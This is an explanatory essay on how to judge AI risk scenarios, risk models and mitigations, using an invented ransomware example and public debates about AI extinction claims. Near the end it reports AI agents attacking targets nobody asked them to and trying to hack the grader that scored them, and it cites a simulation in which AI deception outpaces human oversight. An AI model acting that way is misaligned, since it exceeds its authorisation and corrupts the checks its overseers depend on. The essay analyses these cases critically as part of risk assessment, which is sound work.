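# How to judge AI risk scenarios, risk models and proposed mitigations

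## What a risk model is

A risk model describes the ways something could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and how certain those estimates are. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was an early landmark for nuclear power. It broke reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these into an overall estimate. Regulators now want something similar for advanced AI. Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, commit to "state-of-the-art" risk modelling. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what that means in practice.

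In public arguments about AI, someone may warn that it could kill millions of people or wreck an economy, and a critic may ask how that would happen and what anyone could do about it. The two often talk past each other because they use the same words for different things. Specialists also struggle to agree on terms. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk", and that the committee gave up after four years. A later committee, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), listed seven definitions in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* rather than trying to agree on one. A reader can manage with far fewer terms if each keeps one meaning.

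### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Harm is the damage that occurs, and a useful statement of it includes a unit, such as deaths or dollars, because an adjective like "catastrophic" can describe very different amounts of damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the word for harm on the scale of several million deaths, while California's law on frontier AI, as Jackson and colleagues report it, uses it for more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

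Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the liner Queen Elizabeth. Risk depends on the safeguards as well as the hazard, and adding safeguards reduces the risk but never eliminates it.

An AI system's capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software, is a source of risk. A firm can use that skill to repair its own systems and a criminal can use it to break into them, so the damage depends on who has access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk model and object to developers who present it as the output. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown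 University, notes that developers under the EU code must also examine other sources of risk, including a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, and its affordances, such as the degree of human oversight.

Evidence about capabilities still matters, especially when a capability is missing. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) allows assessors to lower their estimate of a scenario's likelihood if the system lacks a capability that the scenario requires. If the system has the capability, that is much weaker evidence for the scenario, because other obstacles remain.

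Three more terms describe what lies between hazard and harm. To see how they differ, suppose criminals use an AI system to help attack mid-sized firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

- A scenario is one causal path from a hazard to a harm, told step by step: a particular kind of group obtains the system, attacks a firm, gets past its defences and halts its business for a week.
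- A threat model is an account of who or what could cause the harm, by what means, against which target and past which defences. Here that is criminal groups, with AI-assisted ransomware, against mid-sized firms, past their monitoring and their backups. Touzet and colleagues usually reserve the term for cases with an adversary who means harm, but they note that some sources use it more broadly, and an AI system that escapes human direction also needs such an account.
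- A risk model is a set of scenarios with an estimate of how likely and how severe each one is, and of how sure the estimate is.

The ransomware case is an example of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In an accident, a system causes harm that nobody intended, but people can still correct it or switch it off. In loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Authors draw these borders differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, has chapters on misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and lists accidents separately from all three. The distinction still affects how risk is calculated, because a criminal, unlike a burst pipe, learns from failures. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to get into a system. Someone who has failed a hundred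 times uses those failures to design the next attempt, so a model that treats every attempt as independent will understate the chance of an eventual breach.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick proposed that asking about a risk means asking three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. In a later talk, Kaplan gave the example of a fire or explosion with a 0.01% likelihood that would cost $100,000, injure two people and embarrass the company.

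Write sᵢ for a scenario, pᵢ for its probability and xᵢ for its consequence. Each scenario yields a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

In a footnote, the two authors use the same notation to define a hazard as the set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ), which is the risk without the probabilities. By this definition, a frightening story about what an AI system could do, however detailed, describes only a hazard until someone says how likely it is.

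People often want one number, and the triplets supply one. Imagine the same year repeated a great many times, M in all. Scenario i occurs in about pᵢM of those years and does damage xᵢ each time, which makes pᵢxᵢM in total. Add up the scenarios, divide by M, and the result is the average damage per year, or expected harm:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ, with n = N

The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum counts the same event twice. If an event can happen many times a year, its yearly frequency replaces the probability. The unit is harm per period. For monetary harm, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* uses euros per year.

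The sum throws a good deal away. In Kaplan's fire example the expected financial loss is $10, and the two injuries have dropped out because they are not in dollars. Even with a single kind of harm, two quite different risks can have the same expected value. Here are two invented ones, on the assumption that each year is independent of the last:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event in a year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
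| Deaths if it happens | 2 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of 100 or more deaths in a year | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of ten years without the event | about 0.1% | about 99% |

A town facing risk A needs a better ambulance service, but ambulances would hardly help against risk B, which calls for a plan for a disaster that will probably never happen. The last row is especially relevant to AI. Ten quiet years would almost prove that risk A had gone away, but they would be no reassurance about risk B, because we would expect ten quiet years whether or not that risk remained. It is therefore a mistake to infer from a clean record that a rare catastrophe is unlikely, as one could for a risk like A.

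For this reason Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability and consequence". They sorted scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. The resulting curve shows, for any amount of damage, the chance of at least that much. Expected harm is the mean of this curve. According to Aven and colleagues, the mean is informative only for large populations, where many separate losses average out, and for the risk to an individual.

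A single curve is not enough because it doesn't show how much is known about the risk. An estimate of 1% may be based on decades of records or on a guess. Kaplan and Garrick's second, fuller definition replaces each probability with a spread of possible frequencies, some more credible than others. The spread is narrow when the estimate is well documented and wide when it is a guess, and for AI most of the spreads are wide.

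Any list of scenarios may also omit some that nobody has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study said they would never trust its results, because the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis of it is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that no analysis could list every accident, but denied that this counted against building reactors, since any alternative would have unforeseen scenarios too. They proposed adding an entry called "other" to the list and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far. This works tolerably for reactors, because many plants have run for years. It works less well for an AI system that has been in use for a few months and whose successor may have abilities that it lacks. The entry is still worth including, if only because modellers then have to estimate how likely the scenarios they missed are.

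### One warning at four levels of detail

The warning "AI could do enormous damage to business" names only an outcome. It may be true, but a reader cannot check it or tell who should act on it. They can do little more than ask for details or consider the speaker's record.

The claim "Criminals could use AI systems for ransomware attacks" identifies a danger, so a reader knows which specialists to ask and which capability tests and incident records to look up. But the reader cannot tell from it whether AI makes a difference, because criminals used ransomware before they had AI. To judge that, the reader needs the baseline, which is the level of risk without the AI system, and the uplift, which is the increase in attempts, success or damage that the system causes over that baseline.

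The next version is a causal path. A criminal group of moderate skill gains access to a capable AI system and prepares more attacks than it could before. Some get past the defences of a mid-sized firm, the firm doesn't notice in time, its backups fail, and it loses a week of business. A reader can check each step to see where AI helps, where the evidence is thin and where somebody could block the path. Engineers often draw such paths as fault trees or event trees, which are diagrams of how events combine. Jackson and colleagues hold that such a model is useful even before it has any numbers, because building it exposes assumptions and bottlenecks. But a reader can't tell from the path alone whether to spend $10,000 or $10 million on blocking it.

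With estimates, the warning becomes a small risk model. The figures here are illustrative and come from no data:

| | Baseline | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 6% |
| Successful attacks per year | 50 | 90 |
| Average damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $180 million |

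The uplift is $80 million a year. Suppose the evidence is so weak that the modeller would not be surprised by anything from $20 million to $200 million. A reader can now compare this danger with others and weigh it against the cost of a remedy. They can also see that the extra attempts alone would add $50 million, the higher success rate alone would add $20 million, and the remaining $10 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. So it makes sense to look first for ways to limit the number of attempts.

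Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but warn that people give figures too much weight, especially figures that look precise. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that present evidence justifies building very detailed models. If the 6% in the table is a guess, the $180 million is a guess too. It is better to leave figures out of a causal path than to include ones whose origin nobody can explain.

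### Usable for which decision

A risk model can be good enough for one decision and inadequate for another, a point Jackson and colleagues make about the field in general. Three decisions come up often with AI, and the ransomware model is more useful for some of them than for others.

One is whether to release a system. Signatories of the Code of Practice may proceed only if they have determined that each systemic risk they identified, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, with a safety margin. A model of ransomware against mid-sized firms covers only a small part of what they must assess. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for some benefit, and only if there is no safer way to get it. On that view, a release decision also needs information that the ransomware table lacks, about alternatives such as a delay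 or a release to selected customers, and about what the system does for defenders.

A risk model can also be used to judge whether a risk has crossed a threshold, meaning a level fixed in advance above which the decision changes. Suppose a regulator has set the limit at $100 million of added damage a year. The central estimate of $80 million is below the limit, but the upper end of the range is far above it, so the model does not settle whether the risk has crossed it. Missing scenarios add to the problem. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current models are in effect lower bounds because they cover only part of what could go wrong. A lower bound above the limit shows that the risk has crossed it, but one below the limit shows very little. For this use, Jackson and colleagues want conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

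The EU code partly avoids the difficulty. Its signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and may do so in words such as "moderate", but they judge whether risks are acceptable using tiers based on model capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates. A capability is easier to measure than a future loss. However, the argument that a capability leads to harm is then only implicit in the choice of tier, so a reader who wants to check it has to ask the developer for the reasoning.

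Choosing between mitigations, the actions meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, requires the least precision from a risk model, because the order of the options can matter more than the absolute figures. Two models may produce very different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of measures, and Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as a good sign in itself. If limiting the number of attempts prevents more damage than lowering their success rate at both $20 million and $200 million of uplift, and costs the same, a buyer can choose without knowing which figure is right. Deciding whether to buy at all is harder and requires a narrower estimate, because a measure that costs $30 million a year and removes half of the added damage saves $100 million at the top of the range and only $10 million at the bottom.

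## When a demand for concrete scenarios is fair

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment techniques (methods for making an AI system act as its makers intend), agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger added, in the text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might arise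 once AI systems improve themselves.

Many people responded by asking how that could happen, according to *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer reprinted in Hindustan Times. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, Hubinger had given a probability and a consequence but no scenario. Coxon himself wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he added, according to Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. When someone pressed him, he mentioned a new virus and a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* called the argument vague and objected that such events would be crises that could kill people but would not end civilisation.

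### Cowen's request and the replies

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen made a narrower demand. He asked for the leading attempt at a canonical paper, published in a refereed science journal, with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk from artificial general intelligence is fairly high. In a podcast interview that year, he said that about 20 years of serious discussion had not produced a single model.

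Some people replied that the work already existed. The forum post *Where's the foom?* ("foom" is a nickname for runaway self-improvement) lists the three papers they offered: *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (which multiplies a chain of estimated probabilities), *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. None of them was quite what Cowen had described. The post, written after several days of searching, says Cowen was right to ask, because governments, lawyers and insurers could work with a simple model but could do little with more blog posts.

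Others built models. One blogger took a textbook model of an economy in which people trade goods they already own, and made one trader a superintelligent AI with the option of killing the rest and taking their goods. Write eᵢⱼ for the amount of good j that trader i starts with, x₁ⱼ for the amount the AI ends up consuming, and qⱼ for the price. Let k be 1 if the AI kills everyone and 0 if it trades. The AI's budget is then

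Σⱼ qⱼx₁ⱼ = (1 − k) Σⱼ qⱼe₁ⱼ + k Σᵢ Σⱼ qⱼeᵢⱼ

The AI can spend only the value of its own goods when k = 0, but it can spend the value of everyone's goods when k = 1, which is at least as much at the same prices. So the model always has an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and no other equilibrium leaves the AI better off.

The algebra is sound, but the model assumes that an AI would be able to kill everyone, which most sceptics dispute. The blogger conceded this. A commenter pointed out that the model also assumes nobody in its economy produces anything, so the AI loses nothing by killing people who might have made things it wants. The exercise was still useful because a sceptic who accepts the algebra has to say which assumption is wrong, whether it is the AI's power, its goals or the idea that it maximises anything at all. Someone else wrote a small simulation in which alignment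 improves at first, then collapses once the AI is better at deceiving people than they are at overseeing it. According to its builder, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

Another reply was that a mathematical model is the wrong tool for an unprecedented event. One writer imagined someone asking, ten million years ago, for a tested model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. There was no trend to extrapolate, the animals lived on different continents, and a ground sloth would have won a fight. Anyone who foresaw the danger would have had to tell speculative stories about weapons.

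That is a good argument against modelling the whole event, but it doesn't rule out modelling one step. Another participant offered $300 for a model of just one question: how fast the returns to self-improvement diminish. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until the ore runs out. A compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, can also improve itself by recompiling its own code, but the gains soon become tiny. Much of the argument about runaway AI depends on which of these cases AI research resembles, and a model could at least show what to measure to find out.

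### Five demands in one question

"How would that happen?" can be a request for several different things, and answering one may not answer the others. The ransomware figures below are the illustrative ones used earlier.

| Demand | What would satisfy it | In the ransomware example |
|---|---|---|
| A possible path | A causal story that reaches the stated harm and has no impossible step | A group obtains the system, gets past a firm's defences, and the backups fail |
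| A probability | An estimate for a defined event and period, with the reasoning behind it | 6% of serious attempts in a year succeed with AI assistance, against 5% without |
| A formal model | Explicit assumptions that other people can change to see what follows | Attempts × success rate × average damage |
| Empirical evidence | Observations that would be less likely if the claim were false | Groups with access to the system succeed more often than similar groups without it |
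| A remedy | An action, somebody who can take it, and a reason to expect less harm | Firms test whether they can restore their data from backups |

A path is the least demanding of these, since it only has to show that the harm is possible. People often ask for more detail than that, and the detail can mislead them. *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines someone who doubts that the CIA could kill him. Told that its agents could shoot him in the chest, he replies that he will wear a bulletproof vest, and the conversation turns into an argument about the quality of vests. He has ruled out one path, but this lowers the probability of his death only slightly, because the CIA has many other methods. The example works partly because everyone already knows that the CIA has agents, weapons and experience. People disagree about whether a future AI system would have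 comparable means, so asking for a path is more reasonable in that case.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Harford notes that waiting for the deadline is not a satisfactory way to check a forecast of human extinction. Readers therefore have to judge an estimated probability of extinction by its reasoning, which they can't do if they are given only a figure such as 10%.

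A single figure may also hide how much the risk depends on policy, which is what a decision maker most needs to know. In an interview reported in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, Anthropic's chief executive refused to give a figure, saying that the danger depends on choices people have yet to make. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good and bad policy are equally likely, and that the risk is 1% under good policy and 19% under bad policy. The overall risk is then 10%. It would also be 10% if the risk were 10% under either policy, even though policy would then make no difference. Amodei's objection is therefore a good reason to give a separate estimate for each policy, but a poor reason to give no estimate.

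A person can be right about a danger without knowing how to remove it, as a doctor can diagnose an incurable disease. Asking for remedies becomes fair when the speaker wants somebody to act. Coxon did, and he proposed agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models. A critic could fairly say that he had not connected these remedies to a specific scenario.

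### The critics' best case

An essay in Breakthrough Journal makes the general argument for scepticism. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from apocalyptic claims about them. They concluded from this work that people should examine the pathway to the catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise-looking figure. When people do, the new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones and to need less sweeping remedies than the alarm suggested.

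They apply this to a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by RAND, a research organisation. As they describe it, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, yet found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. They could make this serious criticism only because RAND had stated how the extinction would happen. They also object that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if others survived.

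The essay is weaker where it relies on the record so far. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models under reasonable safeguards, and observes that every prominent incident involved models in tests or training. Some of those incidents reached the outside world, including the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. More importantly, Hubinger also thinks the risk from present models is low. Both sides would therefore expect this record, and it can't settle their disagreement, which is about future systems. Evidence about whether bad behaviour becomes more or less common as models grow more capable would help more.

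The essay also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the term both to a model that obeys an instruction to make a weapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. The complaint about usage is fair, but a person can avoid the term and still describe AI systems that act outside human direction and that nobody can readily stop.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments don't hold water, that they are "sci-fi", and that they help the leading laboratories recruit certain kinds of people. A speaker's motive matters when a claim rests on the speaker's authority. Most readers cannot inspect an unreleased model, so when an insider says "trust me, we are frightened", what the insider gains by saying it is relevant. Motive matters much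 less when the insider describes a path to disaster whose steps outsiders can check, because they can judge each step regardless of who proposed it. His criticism is therefore a good reason to ask for such a path, but not a reason to ignore one. The same laboratories can also make money by reassuring people, so the concern about motive applies to their reassurances too.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* takes its standard of evidence from the work that led to the atomic bomb. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, and found that they could not. The Trinity test went ahead three years later. The article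 calls for the same discipline with AI, and mentions Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. It argues that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability.

The article is right that severity can distort a risk estimate. When probability is multiplied by damage, an enormous damage figure can dominate the result, and a careless analyst may never examine the probability. But the history supports a different burden of proof from the one in the article's title. Nobody at Los Alamos had extraordinary evidence that the atmosphere would burn, but they could not at first rule it out, and the people who wanted to set off the bomb did so only after they had. By that precedent, an AI developer who wants to proceed bears at least as much of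 the burden of proof as the person who raises the alarm.

Commenters on *Where's the foom?* pointed out another limit of the comparison. The physicists knew what it meant to calculate ignition, but AI researchers have no general science of intelligence that would let them make an equivalent calculation. The post's author replied that Los Alamos had managed without a model of the bomb's effects on society, and that modelling one core step might be enough for AI too. Another commenter noted that even good physics could fail, since designers of the hydrogen bomb later misjudged how much one form of lithium would add to an explosion.

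### When proof comes too late

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* sets a high standard for the evidence a government should have before it acts. If somebody predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, we would ask for the evidence, and the essay argues that policymakers should treat extinction estimates the same way, because no validated method produced them. It also argues that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it. Yet the essay concedes that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late to act.

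In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also argue that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want early rules to help produce the missing evidence.

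The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some measures are much more burdensome than others. A duty to report serious incidents restricts developers very little, and it gives critics some of the evidence they ask for. A ban on training more capable models would be a heavy burden and needs a much stronger case. The argument about delay should count against a person who demands proof and opposes every means of collecting it. It doesn't support any particular ban, and tobacco companies' past calls for more research don't show that everyone who asks for it is stalling.

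### What the chess argument supports

People asked for a concrete scenario sometimes answer that nobody could know it. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, calls this an annoying catch-22, because we would have to be superintelligent to predict what a superintelligence would do. A chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*, by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, supports a serious version of the answer. Yudkowsky cannot tell what moves Garry Kasparov would make, but he can still expect Kasparov to beat a weaker player. So we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it.

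A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins have the same property, since nobody can predict each toss but about half of many tosses will be heads. The objection helps show where the confidence comes from. For coins, the source is probability theory and long experience, and for chess, it is a record of games. The rating system turns that record into a forecast, in which a lead of D points implies odds of about 10^(D/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700 and the best human ever 2882. That 818-point lead implies odds of roughly 100 to 1. The same post argues that Stockfish wins without understanding every position better than every human, so an AI system would not have to surpass people at everything.

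No comparable record exists for contests between AI systems and humanity. Chess also starts both sides with equal pieces. The blogger titotal tested unequal starts in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* and found that a large enough advantage in material made up for an enormous disadvantage in skill. titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, would have had perhaps one chance in a million of beating Stockfish in an ordinary game, but won about 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook and about half when it started without its two bishops. Stockfish won only one game in ten when it started without its queen.

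The result depends on the engine, however. Stockfish plays as if its opponent will make no mistakes, which is a poor approach when it can win only if the opponent makes them. A reply in *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points to LeelaQueenOdds, an engine built to play without its queen against fallible humans, which does extremely well. One experienced player described being crushed by it from a position that should have been an easy win. So titotal's figures probably understate what a skilled player can do with few resources, and nobody knows which engine a future AI system would resemble.

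The world differs from a chessboard in other ways. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment, whereas a chess player sees the whole board. Alexander replies that his case requires only that AI keep getting more intelligent and eventually surpass people. That would make AI the stronger player, but it wouldn't show how quickly AI could learn what it needed to know. Walsh adds that intelligence is not power. A machine trying to cover the planet in paperclip factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters. This is a good point about an AI system that needs permission, but it is weaker when the system already runs the factories, which is the path that *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* takes most seriously.

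The chess argument refutes the inference "you cannot tell me how it would win, so it would not win". Anyone who uses it still needs separate support for the claims that the AI will be much stronger in the relevant respects, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that people will not start with a decisive advantage.

The argument that "a sufficiently clever attacker will find a way" also cannot rank remedies, because it predicts the same result for the mid-sized firm whether the firm buys better monitoring, tests its backups or does nothing. titotal could rank a rook, two bishops and a queen as chess handicaps, but only by playing the games. *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* argues that because piecemeal fixes are limited, the only really safe course is to pause AI until people know how to make it not want to kill them. Refusing to play chess does avoid losing, but chess is no guide to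 whether a pause would hold or what would happen in the meantime, since both depend on laboratories and governments.

### How to judge a demand

The first test of a fair demand is whether the critic specifies what would satisfy it. Cowen named the kind of publication, the kind of method and the conclusion it should support, so people could tell that the three papers and a toy simulation fell short. The man with the bulletproof vest, by contrast, can reject every answer by asking for another. When a demand is vague, a reader can ask whether the critic wants a path, an estimate, a model, an observation or a remedy. A critic who would accept none of these is using the demand to reject the argument.

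A demand for more detail is then fair if the answer could change a decision. The $30 million measure from the ransomware example, which halves the added damage, pays for itself only if that damage is above $60 million a year. The illustrative range extends well to either side of that figure, so better evidence could change the decision and it is reasonable to ask for it. If new research narrowed the range to $90 million to $150 million, the buyer would have no reason to wait for a more exact figure. The same goes for detail in a path. A firm deciding whether to test its backups needs to know that attackers can get in, but it can usually leave the exact route to specialists.

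Finally, a fair critic holds reassuring claims to the same standard. "People would notice and switch it off" is also a scenario, and whoever offers it should be able to say who would notice, by what sign, and how quickly they could act. Forecasts should be treated equally too. Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Anyone who dismisses Hubinger's 10% for lacking a validated method cannot rely on the project's figures just because they are lower. The project does have the advantage of also forecasting smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. Those forecasts can fail within a few years, which would give people a reason to distrust its forecasts of larger losses.

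## What a credible scenario must state

An unlikely scenario can still be worth reading, but it must state eleven items so that readers can check it. Some fill in the threat model, and others let readers compare the scenario with a world without the AI system or notice if it begins to happen.

- The actor, or the AI system if no person directs it. A teenager, a criminal group and an intelligence service would do different things with the same tool, and the threat of prison doesn't deter them equally.
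- The capability that the path relies on. For loss of control, the scenario also needs the system's tendency to use that capability. A system that could attack a power company but never tries to is no danger on that path.
- Access and resources. Skill achieves little without money, computers, accounts and time, and a company or government can often withhold these more easily than it can withhold skill.
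- The target. A bank and a village school have very different defences, so nobody can assess an attack on "institutions".
- The steps, in order. The order shows where the last chance to intervene lies. Extra detail tends to make a story seem likelier when it should do the opposite, so a writer should include only steps that somebody could test or block.
- The existing defences, with a reason why each one fails. "The alarm rings on Saturday and nobody looks until Monday" is a reason. "The attackers are very clever" isn't.
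- The harm, with its unit and size. Nobody can weigh "chaos" against the price of preventing it.
- The period. A disaster that is almost certain within a thousand years may be a negligible danger next year. A system may also become able to cause a harm long before the harm occurs, so the writer should say which of the two the date refers to.
- The baseline. Without it, a reader may blame AI for harm that would have happened anyway.
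- The signs that would show it starting, and who would see them.
- The facts that would refute it. If a scenario fits whatever happens, no observation can support it either.

Writers need to say beforehand what signs would point to an AI attack, because otherwise any large outage can be mistaken for one. A run of outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026 showed this problem. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the US Homeland Security Secretary said that an unnamed contact in technology believed superintelligence could be responsible, though he himself was 98% certain that these were not cyberattacks. The explanations that emerged included a router installation, a software bug and a network capacity problem.

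A scenario with all eleven items may still be very improbable. Homeland Security Newswire separates threat modelling, which explores what could happen, from the analysis that should follow, which examines demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately.

### The ransomware example in words

Here is the running example with every item filled in. All of it is invented, and the figures are the illustrative ones used earlier.

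The actors are moderately skilled criminal groups that already make their money from extortion. They use a commercial AI system that is good at finding weaknesses in business networks and writing convincing messages. People direct the system, so its only relevant tendency is that it sometimes helps when it should refuse. The groups have paid accounts, enough money for a year's use and enough staff to negotiate with victims. Their targets are firms with a few hundred employees, which can afford a ransom but seldom pay anyone to monitor their networks at night.

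A group uses an AI system to choose target firms and prepare attacks faster, which lets it attempt more attacks in a year. In one attack, the group gets into a firm's network, reaches the systems the firm needs to do business and disables the backups. It then locks the data and demands payment, and the firm closes for a week.

Four defences could stop the attack. The AI provider closes accounts that it catches preparing attacks, but it catches some too late. The firm trains its staff to recognise suspicious messages, but one mistake among several hundred people is enough. Its monitoring raises an alarm at night, but nobody reads it until morning. It keeps backups, but it has never tried to restore the whole business from them, and the attackers can reach some of them. Still, the defences usually work, since 94% of serious attempts fail even with AI assistance.

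A successful attack costs $2 million on average, in lost business and repairs. Over one year the groups make 1,500 serious attempts and succeed in 90, which causes $180 million in damage. The baseline is 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $100 million in damage, so the AI system accounts for the additional $80 million.

Insurers would probably see the first signs in rising claims from mid-sized firms, and the AI provider might notice more accounts preparing attacks. The scenario would be wrong if, over the year, groups that used the system neither attempted more attacks nor succeeded more often than similar groups without it. A general rise in ransomware would not be enough to confirm the scenario, because the rise could have other causes.

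### Amodei's botnet

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, starts from the July break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that, six to twelve months from then, such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller.

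Two news outlets changed the claim when they repeated it. Homeland Security Newswire wrote "much of the internet", and the Los Angeles Times put the damage at "billions of dollars" where Amodei wrote "hundreds of billions". Neither mentions the condition about misalignment. Readers who want to test the claim should start from the original passage, which covers the checklist as follows.

| Item | In the passage that makes the claim |
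|---|---|
| Actor | A swarm of AI agents that acts without human direction |
| Capability and tendency | More capability than the July swarm, by an unstated amount, and similar misalignment |
| Access and resources | Not stated |
| Target | The entire internet |
| Steps | None between the swarm and the botnet |
| Defences | Not stated |
| Harm | Potentially hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Period | The capability could exist between March and September 2027 |
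| Baseline | Not stated |
| Signs | None named, though the July attack serves as a precursor |
| Refuting facts | Not stated |

The tendency is the best-supported item, because agents have already behaved in roughly this way. There is also some evidence about capability. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) mentions researchers at Calif who used AI models to help build a worm that could take over people's WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without a click. This shows that AI can help with one part of such an attack, but people directed the work, so it doesn't show whether a swarm could carry out the whole attack alone.

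The target is the weakest item. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it runs across so many networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. It could mean control of most connected devices, or merely the ability to interrupt the services that most people depend on. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security firm, said that agents would have to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. This is a much smaller task, and it might be enough to cause damage on the scale that Amodei fears, even if the botnet is unrealistic.

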